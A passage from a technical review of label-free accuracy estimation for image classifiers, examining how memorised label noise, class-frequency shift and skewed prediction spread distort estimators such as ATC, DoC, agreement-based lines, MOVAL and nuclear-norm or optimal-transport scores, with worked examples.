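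### Memorising wrong labels or learning how common they are

Neural networks tend to learn from the correct labels first. *Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels* (2020) describes a network trained on CIFAR-10 with 40% of the labels flipped at random. Early in training, the network predicted the true class for many of the mislabelled images, but it eventually memorised their wrong labels. *Gradient Descent with Early Stopping is Provably Robust to Label Noise* (2019) proves, under its assumptions, that a large network fits the correct labels and essentially ignores the wrong ones if training stops early.

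A network that memorises wrong labels also repeats the errors on new images. Nakkiran and Bansal (2020), in *Distributional Generalization*, relabelled 30% of the cats in CIFAR-10 as objects and trained a network to tell animals from objects until it fitted every training label. The network then classified roughly 30% of the cats in the test set as objects, while its classifications of other animals were largely unaffected. It behaved as if it chose each answer at random, with the same probabilities as in the noisy labels, although the best rule would have been to call every cat an animal, since 70% of the cat labels were right.

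Chen, Liao and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding and Utilizing Deep Neural Networks Trained with Noisy Labels*, turn this behaviour into a formula. If a share $T_{ij}$ of the training examples from class $i$ has the label $j$, a memorising network gives new examples from class $i$ the answer $j$ with the same probability. Under symmetric noise its true accuracy is then $1-\varepsilon$ at best. Its accuracy against equally noisy labels is

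$$(1-\varepsilon)^2+\frac{\varepsilon^2}{K-1},$$

which is the earlier formula for measured accuracy with $a=1-\varepsilon$. When they trained a network on half of a noisy CIFAR-10 and scored it on the other half, the results followed this curve closely.

A network can also learn the noisy class probabilities without memorising individual labels. With ten classes and 20% symmetric noise, such a network gives the true class a probability of 0.8 and each other class about 0.02. It predicts the most probable class, so its answer is still right. Nakkiran and Bansal found that early stopping, stronger regularisation (a penalty on complex solutions) and majority votes among several networks all bring a classifier closer to this ideal.

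The table compares the two outcomes in an idealised case with ten classes, 20% symmetric noise and no other source of error. The figures come from the formulas.

| | Learns the noisy class probabilities | Memorises the wrong labels |
|---|---|---|
| True accuracy | 100% | 80% |
| Average confidence | 80% | Up to 100% |
| Accuracy against equally noisy validation labels | 80% | 64.4% |

Raw average confidence thus underestimates one network's accuracy by 20 points and overestimates the other's by up to 20 points. If the validation labels are as noisy as the training labels, the underconfident network appears perfectly calibrated, because its average confidence and measured accuracy are both 80%.

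Correct validation labels make it possible to measure the gap on the source, but DoC is accurate only if the gap is the same size on the target. Suppose the underconfident network cannot recognise 30% of the target images and gives all ten classes a probability of 0.1 on them. Its average confidence is $0.7\times0.8+0.3\times0.1=59\%$ and its accuracy is $0.7+0.3\times0.1=73\%$. The gap shrinks from 20 points to 14, so DoC's estimate of 79% is six points too high.

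Experiments support the underconfidence more clearly than the overconfidence. *ProSelfLC* (2022) reports results for two networks trained at three rates of symmetric noise. Before the networks began to fit the wrong labels, their accuracy was much higher than their confidence. Later they were overconfident on the mislabelled training examples and underconfident on the correctly labelled ones, but their miscalibration on test data was small. A memorising network's confidence on new images may therefore be much lower than the 100% in the table.

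Training methods designed for noisy labels do not necessarily correct a classifier's confidence scores. *When Accuracy Is Not Enough* (2026) found that a more accurate network's scores did not necessarily distinguish its mistakes on familiar data from unfamiliar inputs. The two groups' scores overlapped mainly for mistakes made with low confidence. ATC and DoC both use a fall in confidence to estimate a fall in accuracy, so high accuracy after such training is weak evidence that either will work.

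Estimators based on the spread of predictions across classes can miss the damage from label noise. In *Robustness of Probabilistic Models to Low-Quality Data* (2025), heavy label noise lowered an image classifier's accuracy while its predicted class frequencies stayed very close to the true ones. A score based only on those frequencies would not reflect the loss. Noise that favours particular classes does shift the frequencies. For example, a network that classifies 30% of cats as objects also predicts too many objects.

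Most of these experiments flip labels artificially, which may exaggerate memorisation. *The Dynamic of Consensus in Deep Networks* (2022) reports hardly any overfitting on Clothing1M, a dataset of clothing photographs, although more than 35% of its labels are thought to be wrong.

### When higher source accuracy means lower target accuracy

Among classifiers trained for the same task, those with higher source accuracy usually have higher target accuracy. When the two accuracies are plotted against each other, the points often lie near a rising line, a pattern known as "accuracy on the line". *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that memorising noisy labels can make the line slope downwards.

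In their first experiment, they trained classifiers to tell digits below five from the rest in Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with added colour. In the training data, they flipped some of the labels and made colour partly predictive of the label. The target data had correct labels and a weaker link between colour and label. They trained small networks of many widths until each fitted its training labels perfectly. Networks with higher source accuracy also had higher target accuracy when the noise rate was low, but lower target accuracy when it was high.

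The second experiment used satellite images of five types of site, such as military facilities. The researchers paired each type with a region of the world, and 90% of the training images followed this pairing, so a network could use the region as a shortcut. The target images came from a later period. Sanyal and colleagues trained about 400 networks, varying the architecture, width, learning rate and regularisation, and compared four conditions.

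| Training condition | Relation between source and target accuracy |
|---|---|
| Correct labels, fitted perfectly | Positive |
| Noise probability 0.5, fitted perfectly | Negative |
| Noise probability 0.5, not fitted perfectly | Positive but weaker |
| Noise probability 0.5, no link between region and type of site | Almost none |

The networks in the third row stopped training early, had stronger regularisation or were narrower. In these data, the reversal therefore required both memorised noise and a shortcut. Noise without the shortcut removed the relation but did not reverse it.

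The paper's theorem explains how a reversal can happen in a linear classifier for two classes, which adds up weighted features and answers according to the sign of the total. A few "signal" features determine the true label, the remaining "nuisance" features are irrelevant to it, and the shift changes only the nuisance features. The theorem has three conditions:

- The classifier gives substantial weight to the nuisance features it uses, with upper and lower limits on the size of each weight.
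- On average, the shift moves those features in the direction that lowers the classifier's total.
- The totals of the examples it places in the positive class are small enough for the combined push to overturn them.

Let $n$ be the number of nuisance features in use, $\tau$ and $M$ the smallest and largest sizes of their weights, $\gamma$ the average push against the weights, $\sigma$ the spread of the shift and $C$ the largest positive total. The probability that the shift overturns a positive answer is then at least

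$$1-e^{-\Gamma},\qquad \Gamma=\frac{n(\tau\gamma-C/n)^2}{2\sigma^2M^2}.$$

For example, take $\tau=M=0.1$, $\gamma=0.25$, $\sigma=0.5$ and $C=1$. With 50 nuisance features in use, the guaranteed probability is 22%. With 100, it is 99%.

Label noise makes the first condition likely, even though it does not appear in the formula. The signal features cannot reproduce a wrong label, so a classifier that fits wrong labels has to use nuisance features. More data can make this worse. In a simulation with 20% of the training labels flipped, larger training sets raised source accuracy but lowered target accuracy. Both accuracies were measured against correct labels, so errors in the test labels do not explain the opposite trends.

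The second condition is the most questionable. In the simulation, the researchers used the trained classifier's weights to construct a shift that pointed against them. They argue that a real shift is very unlikely to be exactly neutral. But in their tests the relation reversed only when the shift was within about 45 degrees of pointing directly against the weights, and it became positive again as the angle approached 90 degrees. The shift caused by an arbitrary change of hospital need not point so directly against the weights, though the shift caused by losing a shortcut that the classifier relies on might.

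A reversal matters most for estimators that use a line across models. One such method relies on the finding that agreement rates between pairs of models often follow the same line as the models' accuracy. Measuring agreement requires no labels, so one can fit the line to agreement rates on source and target, then use it to estimate a model's target accuracy from its source accuracy. In *Can Circuit Alignment Predict OOD Generalization?* (2026), a version called ALine-D needed a pool of 48 models and had a mean absolute error of about five points on three image benchmarks.

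Suppose such a line gives target estimates of 60% and 70% for models with source accuracies of 80% and 90%. If memorised noise has reversed the true relation, so that the target accuracies are actually 70% and 60%, both estimates are ten percentage points off and the hospital will choose the worse model. A similar reversal in agreement rates would give some warning, but Sanyal and colleagues did not test for one. Their result also provides little evidence about score plus regression, which fits its line across many datasets for a single model.

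A perfect fit to training labels known to be partly wrong is one warning sign, and we can check for it without target labels. But a classifier can also learn the noise without fitting the labels perfectly. The network of Chen, Liao and colleagues, trained with 70% label noise on randomly cropped and mirrored images, fitted only 58% of its training labels but still reproduced the noise on new images.

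Later work gives another reason to distrust a rising line. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shows that the positive relation can be an artefact of pooling dissimilar target examples, so a line that holds for a hospital's patients as a whole may fail for some groups of them. Few studies follow up directly on label noise. *Self-Ensemble Post Learning for Noisy Domain Generalization* (2025) reviews studies of noise combined with distribution shift, but these cover training methods, the detection of unfamiliar inputs and a drug-discovery benchmark, not accuracy estimators.

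### Disagreement between networks trained on noisy labels

The theorem of Jiang and colleagues, that disagreement equals error on average for a calibrated ensemble of training runs, also holds for more than two classes. The ensemble is calibrated if, across all examples and classes, a class that a share $q$ of the runs outputs for an example is that example's label in a share $q$ of cases, for every $q$. If calibration is imperfect, disagreement and error differ on average by at most the ensemble's calibration error.

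That limit is loose. For CIFAR-10 networks with different starting weights, the gap was 3.0 points, while the calibration error of 100 networks was 9.8 points. For ensembles of two networks, the calibration error was about 45 points, yet a single pair's disagreement was still close to the pair's error.

The theorem applies to whichever labels the ensemble is calibrated to. If those are noisy labels, disagreement equals the error against the noisy labels, not the true error. Take two memorising networks trained on separate samples with symmetric noise, and assume that they err independently. They agree when both are right or when both make the same mistake, so their disagreement rate is

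$$1-(1-\varepsilon)^2-\frac{\varepsilon^2}{K-1}.$$

With ten classes and 20% noise, the networks disagree on 35.6% of examples, which equals their error rate against equally noisy labels. The estimator therefore returns an accuracy of 64.4%, although their true accuracy is 80%. If both networks had ignored the noise, they would agree on the right answers and the estimate would be correct.

Both networks usually train on the same examples, so the same wrong labels can lead them to the same mistakes. If they shared every mistake, they would never disagree, and the estimated accuracy would be 100% instead of 80%. Memorised noise can therefore raise or lower the estimate. These figures come from the formula, and no published experiment appears to have tested them directly.

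Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, argue that the theorem is least useful in the cases where it is most needed. They trained 25 networks on CIFAR-10 and tested them on CIFAR-10 and on CINIC-10, which adds shrunken ImageNet images of the same classes. Calibration worsened on both sets as they included examples with more disagreement between the networks, and it was worse overall on CINIC-10. They also call the argument circular, because checking calibration requires target labels, and anyone who has those labels can measure the error directly.

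Noisy labels make this problem worse. A memorising ensemble may pass a hospital's calibration check on its source data, because the labels used for the check contain the same noise that the networks reproduce.

Still, disagreement often works better than the theorem can explain. In Kirsch and Gal's tests, the gap between disagreement and error levelled off even as calibration worsened. *ODP-Bench* (2025) found poor calibration on two shifted image sets, but the rank correlation between agreement and accuracy was 0.926 on ImageNet-R and 0.979 on RxRx1. RxRx1 had the higher correlation despite its worse calibration.

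Label noise could still distort the estimates even if the rank correlation were high. The formula for independent errors gives disagreement rates of 18.9% and 35.6% for memorising networks trained with 10% and 20% label noise. These rates rank the networks correctly but are nearly twice their true error rates.

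## How skewed class frequencies distort confidence-based estimators

An accuracy estimate can go wrong even when every label is correct, because the classes occur in different proportions at the new site. Pure label shift, where only these proportions change, is the easiest case to analyse. The examples within each class follow the same distribution as before, so the classifier is right on the same share of each class and its confidences within each class are distributed the same way. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) relies on this stability, which means that a classifier's true and false positive rates, measured on source data, remain good estimates for the target.

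### Errors that stop cancelling

Let $\pi_s(k)$ and $\pi_t(k)$ be the frequencies of class $k$ in the source and target, and $a_k$ the classifier's accuracy on examples of that class. Let $r_k$ be the estimator's reading for the class, meaning the estimate it would give for those examples alone. For average confidence, the reading is their mean confidence. For ATC, it is the share of them above the threshold, and for DoC it is their mean confidence minus the correction $C_S-A_S$. The error on the target is then

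$$\hat A_T-A_T=\sum_k \pi_t(k)\,(r_k-a_k).$$

Fitting ATC or DoC to correct source labels makes the same sum zero at the source frequencies, $\sum_k\pi_s(k)(r_k-a_k)=0$. Subtracting one from the other gives

$$\hat A_T-A_T=\sum_k\big(\pi_t(k)-\pi_s(k)\big)(r_k-a_k).$$

The estimator may therefore overestimate accuracy on some classes and underestimate it on others. These errors cancel at the class frequencies of the source data, so the overall estimate looks correct there, but they no longer cancel when the class frequencies change.

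In a hypothetical example, a two-class classifier is right on 95% of the first class and 65% of the second, while ATC estimates its accuracy at 88% and 72%. The source data has equal numbers of each class, so the overall accuracy and the overall estimate are both 80%.

| Class frequencies | True accuracy | ATC estimate | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90/10 | 92% | 86.4% | −5.6 |
| 50/50 | 80% | 80% | 0 |
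| 10/90 | 68% | 73.6% | +5.6 |

ATC underestimates accuracy when the easy class dominates and overestimates it when the hard class does. A clinic with many difficult cases would therefore get an overestimate, which is the more dangerous error. With more than two classes, the error is at most the share of examples that would have to change class to turn one mix into the other, multiplied by the range of $r_k-a_k$ across classes. Here that bound is 40% of 14 points, or 5.6 points.

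The formula also applies to the earlier example of scans with a dark patch, where the confidences were calibrated on the source. Sick patients had an average confidence of 76.25% and an accuracy of 90%, while healthy patients had 83.75% and 70%. When the share of sick patients fell from 50% to 20%, the formula gives an error of $0.3\times13.75+0.3\times13.75=8.25$ points, which matches the overestimate found earlier.

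DoC follows the same rule. Suppose the two-class classifier has a confidence of 90% whenever it predicts the first class and 70% whenever it predicts the second. Its average source confidence is 83%, so DoC subtracts three points from the average confidence on any target set. It therefore estimates an accuracy of 86% on examples that belong to the first class and 74% on examples that belong to the second. The overall estimate is 7.2 points too low when the classes are split 90/10 and 7.2 points too high when they are split 10/90.

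Wrong validation labels add a separate error to the one from class skew. With 10% symmetric noise, measured source accuracy is 74% instead of 80%, and every DoC estimate drops by six points. The total error becomes −13.2 points at 90/10 but +1.2 at 10/90, where the two errors offset each other.

### Why one correction cannot suit common and rare classes

Classifiers trained on imbalanced data often mistake rare classes for common ones but seldom do the reverse. In *Estimating Model Performance under Domain Shifts with Class-Specific Confidence Scores*, Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2022) attribute a bias in confidence to this pattern. Predictions of a common class are right less often than their confidence implies, because they include many missed rare cases, while predictions of a rare class are right more often than their confidence implies.

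Part of the bias follows from Bayes' rule and would occur even if training had no faults. For example, the same symptoms make flu more likely during flu season than at other times (*A General Framework for Abstention Under Label Shift*, 2018). *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (Flores, Smith and colleagues, 2025) adjusts for label shift between two classes by multiplying the odds of a class by the ratio of its new prior odds to its old ones. Suppose 90% of the training examples belong to class A and the classifier is perfectly calibrated at that frequency. On an image with no useful evidence, it outputs A with 90% confidence, but in a balanced validation set it would be right on only half of such images. When it outputs class B with 60% confidence, the odds of B are 1.5 to 1 in the training mix and 13.5 to 1 in the balanced set, so it would be right 93% of the time there.

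Imbalance can harm calibration through overfitting even when the training and validation sets have the same class frequencies, a case where Bayes' rule doesn't explain the miscalibration. *A statistical theory of overfitting for imbalanced classification* (2025) analyses a linear classifier that separates two classes by the widest possible margin. All the calibration errors it measures grow as the rare class shrinks. *Correcting Class Imbalance in Prior-Data Fitted Networks for Tabular Classification* (2026) finds a related pattern in TabPFN, a pretrained network that takes a table of labelled examples as part of its input. TabPFN was well calibrated when those examples were balanced, but its predictions leaned further towards the majority class as the examples became more imbalanced.

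A single temperature or DoC correction moves all confidences in the same direction, but the common and rare predictions need opposite changes. In the two-class example, suppose the second class was rare in training. On 1,000 balanced validation examples, the classifier predicts the first class 650 times, with 90% confidence, and is right 73.1% of the time. It predicts the second class 350 times, with 70% confidence, and is right 92.9% of the time. Subtracting three points from every confidence makes the overall average correct. But the first group is still 13.9 points overconfident, and the second has gone from 22.9 to 25.9 points underconfident. A single ATC threshold has the same weakness, because if it is too strict for one group of predictions, it must be too lenient for the other.

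"Overconfident on common classes" here refers to the predicted class. The label-shift formula groups examples by their true class, which can change the sign of the bias. The same classifier is overconfident when it predicts the first class, but DoC estimates 86% accuracy on examples that truly belong to that class, nine points below the classifier's actual accuracy on them. This difference matters for any method that tries to correct the bias class by class.

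### Class-wise calibration in MOVAL

MOVAL, the tool that Li and colleagues tested on the skin-lesion collections, fits a separate correction for each class. The first step is to sort the source validation examples by the class the classifier predicts. For each class $j$, let $n_j$ be the number of such predictions and $\alpha_j$ the share that are right. MOVAL then adapts the usual estimators:

- Class-specific temperature scaling chooses a temperature $T_j$ at which the average confidence of the $n_j$ predictions equals $\alpha_j$.
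- Class-specific DoC computes $d_j$, the average confidence of those predictions minus $\alpha_j$, and subtracts it from the confidence of every target example predicted as $j$.
- Class-specific ATC finds a threshold $t_j$ that leaves a share $\alpha_j$ of those predictions above it.

A fourth variant applies the class-specific temperatures first and then the thresholds. On the target data, each example gets the parameter for its predicted class, and the accuracy estimate is the average of the corrected values. In the two-class example, class-specific DoC would lower the confidence of the first group by 16.9 points and raise that of the second by 22.9.

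MOVAL can also replace the maximum probability with entropy, Doctor, or Energy. Doctor uses the sum of the squared probabilities, and Energy combines the network's raw scores before they become probabilities. The MOVAL ensemble averages the corrected probabilities of three estimators. For classification accuracy, the first uses temperatures and then thresholds on maximum probability, the second does the same with entropy, and the third uses thresholds on Energy. The choice of estimators changes with the task and the metric. If Li and colleagues chose them by looking at the test results, some of the ensemble's advantage comes from that selection.

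They tested MOVAL on three classification tasks (CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and HAM10000 skin lesions) and three segmentation tasks, in which a network assigns a class to every pixel of a heart, prostate or brain scan. For the two CIFAR tasks, they cut the training sets so that the most common class had 100 times as many images as the rarest (an imbalance ratio of 100), but left the validation and test sets unchanged.

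The reported total of 6,572 test settings includes a lot of repetition. It is made up of 449 target conditions, each counted five times (once per metric), plus 596 settings with other training methods and 3,731 with less validation data. Of the 449 conditions, 421 are artificial alterations such as blur or rotation, and 28 are real changes of site or scanner.

The table shows the MAE of the accuracy estimates, in percentage points, with maximum probability as the score. The first number in each pair is for one global parameter and the second for class-specific ones.

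| Estimator | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Skin lesions, seven real sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | 6.5 → 7.1 | 6.1 → 5.8 | 11.0 → 11.1 |
| DoC | 11.7 → 10.9 | 9.0 → 8.5 | 15.3 → 15.1 |
| ATC | 4.1 → 3.5 | 4.2 → 3.9 | 8.3 → 6.0 |
| Temperature scaling, then ATC | 5.0 → 2.8 | 2.7 → 2.2 | 6.9 → 4.7 |
| MOVAL ensemble | 2.8 | 2.5 | 3.9 |

Class-specific parameters helped the threshold methods most and made little difference to temperature scaling. Across all four scores and 197 classification conditions, they reduced the MAE from 6.64 to 5.81 points. This result is weak evidence about real sites, since 190 of the conditions are altered CIFAR images.

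The ensemble's MAE averaged 3.09 over the three tasks, compared with 4.86 for the best existing method. But the class-specific version of the last single estimator in the table achieved most of this gain alone, with an average MAE of 3.2. Combining scores reduced the error on the skin lesions from 4.7 to 3.9 points but didn't help on the CIFAR sets.

In the 2022 paper, Li and colleagues reported an 18% improvement on skin lesions from other institutions. ATC's error fell from 7.1 to 5.8 points over six collections, but the difference was not statistically significant in their own test. On artificially altered CIFAR-10 images, the error fell significantly, from 4.6 to 2.8 points.

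Class-specific parameters can become unreliable when the network is trained with methods that favour rare classes. After a method that demands a wider margin for rare classes, class-specific parameters raised the error of ATC on CIFAR-10 from 4.5 to 6.4 points, and the ensemble's error was 12.4. After a method that gives rare classes more weight late in training, the ensemble's error was 5.5, compared with 4.4 for temperature scaling followed by a single ATC threshold. Li and colleagues attribute the losses to larger changes in which classes the network confuses once the images change. Sharing one parameter among the eight most often predicted classes and another between the remaining two reduced the ensemble's error to 11.5 after the first method and 3.7 after the second.

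The other experiment varied the amount of validation data for CIFAR-10. The ensemble's MAE for accuracy was 2.8 points with 3,000 examples, 2.9 with 600, 3.9 with 150 and 4.6 with 90. The paper's practical advice equates 5% of the validation data with about 60 examples per class, but 5% of 3,000 is 150, or about 15 per class. Sixty per class would be 600 examples, which gave estimates nearly as good as the full set did. Pairing the ten classes into five groups reduced the MAE with 90 examples from 4.6 to 3.9 points.

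### Does class-wise calibration withstand label shift?

MOVAL indexes its parameters by predicted class, so what it calls the accuracy of class $j$, $\alpha_j$, is the class's precision, the share of predictions of $j$ that are right. The 2022 paper states explicitly that the prediction, not the ground truth, determines the class. It has to at this step, because the target examples have no labels. The formulas therefore do not support Li and colleagues' claim that class-wise alignment is robust to label shift because it tracks performance for each class separately.

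Precision changes with class frequencies even when the classifier's accuracy on every class stays the same. If $q_{kj}$ is the probability that the classifier predicts $j$ for an example of class $k$, the precision of class $j$ on the target is

$$\frac{\pi_t(j)\,q_{jj}}{\sum_k\pi_t(k)\,q_{kj}}.$$

When class $j$ becomes rarer, fewer predictions of $j$ are correct, while the classifier still mistakes other classes for $j$. Popordanoska, Radevski and colleagues (2023) derive this dependence on class frequency for any classifier output in *Estimating calibration error under label shift without labels*. They also find higher calibration error on balanced targets after training on long-tailed data.

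The next table applies this to the two-class example, with 90% confidence in every prediction of the first class and 70% in every prediction of the second. All figures come from the formulas.

| Class frequencies | Precision, first class | Precision, second class | True accuracy | DoC | Class-specific DoC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90/10 | 96.1% | 59.1% | 92% | 84.8% | 75.3% |
| 50/50 | 73.1% | 92.9% | 80% | 80% | 80% |
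| 10/90 | 23.2% | 99.2% | 68% | 75.2% | 84.7% |

Class-specific DoC is wrong by 16.7 points in both skewed mixes, more than twice the error of ordinary DoC, and its estimate rises as accuracy falls. The correction treats predictions of the second class as very reliable, so the estimate rises as those predictions become more common. It doesn't account for the additional second-class examples that are misclassified as the first class, which make predictions of the first class less accurate.

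With two classes, the class-specific correction always shifts DoC's estimate in this direction if the classifier is better than chance and more overconfident when it predicts the first class than the second. The correction raises the reading for the second class and lowers the reading for the first. ATC could do better than the example suggests, because confidence usually varies within a predicted class. If the added mistakes have low confidence, many fall below ATC's threshold.

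The one direct experiment on this question gives a more favourable result. Li and colleagues tested a network trained on imbalanced CIFAR-10 on altered images from only the two rarest classes. Across 16 combinations of four estimators and four scores, class-specific parameters lowered the average error from 27.0 to 21.7 points. With all ten classes present, they lowered it from 7.2 to 6.0 points. Class-specific parameters removed about a fifth of the error in both cases, but the label shift still more than tripled the remaining error.

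The gain was again largest for the threshold methods. With maximum probability as the score, ATC's error fell from 23.1 to 15.7 points and DoC's only from 36.1 to 34.1. DoC may have improved here, and not in the two-class example, because an image from a rare class can be mistaken for any of several common classes. If the network assigns most of these images to classes that it predicts too confidently, the class-specific corrections correctly lower the estimate. Li and colleagues report no result for the ensemble in this test. One uncalibrated score, Energy, had an error of 8.6 points, lower than every calibrated method, but this was probably luck, since its error on the ordinary test images was 29.4.

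The seven skin-lesion collections cannot isolate the effect of class frequencies, because cameras and patients change along with them. Li and colleagues write that MOVAL works best when the class ratios of the validation and target data match, and they recommend a manual review when the estimated ratios differ substantially. Adjusting the parameters to a new class mix requires an estimate of the target's class frequencies. Moreo (2025) proves in *On the Interconnections of Calibration, Quantification, and Classifier Accuracy Prediction* that a perfect method for calibration, class-frequency estimation or accuracy prediction would also solve the other two.

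### What accuracy hides when classes are skewed

Even a perfect accuracy estimate can be a poor guide to whether a classifier is useful. Ordinary moles make up 67% of the images in HAM10000, 99% of those in a collection that Li and colleagues label VIE, and 34% of those in another, BCN. A program that calls every lesion an ordinary mole would be 99% accurate on VIE and 34% accurate on BCN, and would miss every melanoma in both. Flores and colleagues conclude that comparing accuracies between samples with different class frequencies is generally not meaningful. They add that accuracy treats a missed disease and a false alarm as equally serious.

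Sensitivity, the share of a class's true examples that the classifier finds, does not change under pure label shift. In the two-class example it stays at 95% and 65%, and so does the average of the two, known as balanced accuracy, at 80%. F1 combines sensitivity with precision:

$$F_1=\frac{2\times\text{precision}\times\text{sensitivity}}{\text{precision}+\text{sensitivity}}.$$

F1 depends on class frequencies because precision does, and it can fall when accuracy rises. When the second class falls from 50% to 10% of the examples, accuracy rises from 80% to 92%, while the F1 of the second class falls from 76% to 62%. If the second class is the disease, F1 is the more relevant measure.

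MOVAL estimates precision, sensitivity and F1 without target labels by using calibrated probabilities in place of the missing labels. Suppose a classifier predicts melanoma for 110 of 1,000 patients, with an average calibrated probability of 0.6, so that an estimated 66 of those predictions are correct. If the melanoma probabilities of all 1,000 patients add up to 100, the estimated number of melanomas is 100. Estimated precision is then 66/110, or 60%, estimated sensitivity is 66/100, or 66%, and estimated F1 is about 63%. The calculation also needs a melanoma probability for patients whose predicted class is something else. MOVAL splits the probability not assigned to the predicted class evenly among the other classes, which is crude when one of them is much more likely than the rest. It also fits separate parameters for each measure so that the estimate matches the true value on the validation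 set.

In the classification tests, the estimates of F1, sensitivity and precision were much less accurate than those of accuracy. The ensemble's MAE was 14.8 points for F1, 15.8 for sensitivity and 24.1 for precision, compared with 20.6, 19.4 and 27.3 for the best existing methods. On CIFAR-10, its MAE was 31.6 points for precision but only 2.8 for accuracy. These two figures come from different combinations of estimators, but a single combination could also produce such a gap. In overall accuracy, errors of opposite sign cancel and classes that the network seldom predicts have little weight, whereas the precision figure averages the absolute error of every class. Li and colleagues advise treating the precision estimates as no more than a rough guide when the class of interest is very rare or its frequency has changed.

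The area under the ROC curve (AUC) measures how well the scores rank examples of one class above the others. Pure label shift does not change it, and the ensemble estimated it with an MAE of 8.1 points. But a good ranking does not guarantee good decisions at the threshold a clinic uses. Flores and colleagues point out that AUC describes an ideally calibrated version of the classifier, so it can overstate how reliable the real one is.

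The difference in error between accuracy and F1 estimates is clearest in segmentation, because nearly every pixel in a brain scan is background. On scans from twelve scanners absent from the training data, the ensemble's estimates were off by an average of 0.1 points for accuracy and 25.5 points for lesion F1.

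## How skewed classes distort estimators that use the spread of predictions

Scores based on the spread of predictions have some of the best published results on balanced data. But when the classes in the target data are skewed, predictions are uneven across classes even if the classifier gets every example right, so a score that uses unevenness as a sign of failure will underestimate accuracy.

### Why uneven predictions suggest errors

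The main evidence for using spread to estimate accuracy comes from *Confidence and Dispersity Speak* (Deng, Suh and colleagues, 2023). They altered the ImageNet validation set with 19 corruptions, such as blur, at five strengths each, which produced 95 versions. For each version, they counted how many images a network assigned to each class and measured how even the counts were. In four networks of different designs, the rank correlation between evenness and accuracy was above 0.95. They suggest that a shift in the data often squeezes the network's internal features into a few clusters, so the network assigns most images to a few classes.

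Spread also adds information that confidence lacks. On photographs of 200 bird species, a score based only on the confidence of individual predictions had an average rank correlation of 0.885 with accuracy. Adding a term for spread raised the average to 0.995.

There is an arithmetic reason for the connection too. Let $\hat\pi(k)$ be the share of predictions in class $k$ and $\pi_t(k)$ the true share of that class in the target. The gap between the two sets of frequencies is

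$$d=\frac12\sum_k|\hat\pi(k)-\pi_t(k)|.$$

*Characterizing Out-of-Distribution Error via Optimal Transport* (Lu, Qin and colleagues, 2023) points out that the error rate cannot be smaller than $d$. If a classifier puts 90% of a balanced two-class target in the first class, at least 40% of its predictions are wrong. Uneven predictions on a balanced target therefore prove that the classifier has made errors.

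The proof fails without the true class frequencies. Suppose a classifier assigns 900 of 1,000 target examples to the first class and 100 to the second, each with a probability of 1. Its accuracy is at most 60% if the target is balanced, but could be 100% if 900 of the examples belong to the first class. The outputs are the same in both cases, so any score computed from them alone is also the same.

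These estimators can also overestimate accuracy. If a classifier split its predictions evenly between two classes whose true frequencies are 90% and 10%, the spread would look perfect even though at least 40% of the predictions would be wrong.

### Four scores for a perfect classifier

Let $p_i$ be the vector of class probabilities for target example $i$, and $\bar p$ the average of these vectors over all $m$ examples. The entropy of a vector, $H(p)=-\sum_k p(k)\ln p(k)$, is zero when one class has all the probability and reaches its maximum, $\ln K$, when all $K$ classes are equally probable.

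**Class entropy** measures spread alone:

$$H(\bar p).$$

**Information maximisation (IM)** subtracts the average uncertainty of the individual predictions, so it is highest when predictions are both confident and evenly spread:

$$H(\bar p)-\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m H(p_i).$$

**The normalised nuclear norm** combines the same two properties. It arranges the probability vectors as the rows of a matrix $P$ and adds up the matrix's singular values, which measure how far the rows extend in independent directions. Dividing by the largest possible total gives a score of at most 1:

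$$\frac{\lVert P\rVert_*}{\sqrt{\min(m,K)\,m}}.$$

**Confidence optimal transport (COT)** estimates the error rate directly. It assigns each target example a label, with the overall label frequencies fixed at those of the source, and chooses the assignment that best fits the classifier's outputs. Its estimate is the average misfit:

$$\hat e_{\text{COT}}=\min_{y_1,\dots,y_m}\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m\bigl(1-p_i(y_i)\bigr).$$

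Lu and colleagues write this as a Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance that probability must move to turn one distribution into another. They measure the distance between a probability vector and a label as the largest difference between matching entries, with the label written as a vector that has a 1 for its class and 0 elsewhere. This difference equals one minus the probability of that label, so the two forms agree.

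Each score can usefully be checked on a classifier that makes no mistakes and gives every prediction a probability of 1. The nuclear norm of its prediction matrix is the sum of the square roots of the class counts. With 500 examples in each of two classes, the singular values are both 22.36, and their sum is the maximum, 44.72. With 900 and 100 examples, the singular values are 30 and 10, so the score, which is the norm divided by its maximum, is $40/44.72=0.894$.

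The table gives results for this case and for ten classes whose sizes decrease exponentially, with the rarest class a tenth as large as the most common. All values come from the formulas.

| Score for a perfect, fully confident classifier | Balanced target | Two classes, 90/10 | Ten classes, imbalance ratio 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class entropy, as a share of its maximum | 1 | 0.469 | 0.899 |
| IM, as a share of its maximum | 1 | 0.469 | 0.899 |
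| Normalised nuclear norm | 1 | 0.894 | 0.940 |
| COT's estimated error, balanced source | 0% | 40% | 29% |
| True error | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Class entropy and IM agree because IM subtracts the uncertainty of individual predictions, which is zero when predictions are fully confident. COT's error estimate is the share of correct predictions that would have to change class to match a balanced source. If the source had the same skew as the target, COT would correctly estimate zero error. The version in the 2025 benchmark by Deng and colleagues would still estimate some error, because it compares predictions with equal class frequencies instead of the source's.

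### How a lower score becomes a low accuracy estimate

The first three scores are not accuracies, so researchers need to fit a line that converts them to accuracy estimates, as in score plus regression. If they fit the line on balanced data, any fall in the score lowers the estimated accuracy, even when class skew caused the fall.

A line through two points can convert the nuclear norm score into an estimated accuracy. On a balanced target, a perfect classifier has a score of 1 and an accuracy of 100%, while one that puts every example in the same class with full confidence has a score of $1/\sqrt K$ and an accuracy of $1/K$. With two classes, the second point is an accuracy of 50% at a score of 0.707, so the slope is about 1.71. At a 90/10 split, a perfect classifier scores 0.894, which gives an estimated accuracy of 82%. For the ten-class target, the slope is about 1.32 and the estimate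 is 92%.

Skew can also change how the estimates rank the targets. Suppose the classifier's true accuracy on another, balanced ten-class target is 95%, and the target's score lies exactly on the line. The estimate would be 95%, higher than the estimate for the skewed target where the classifier is always right. If all the targets are about equally skewed, the ranking is more likely to stay the same, because all their scores fall.

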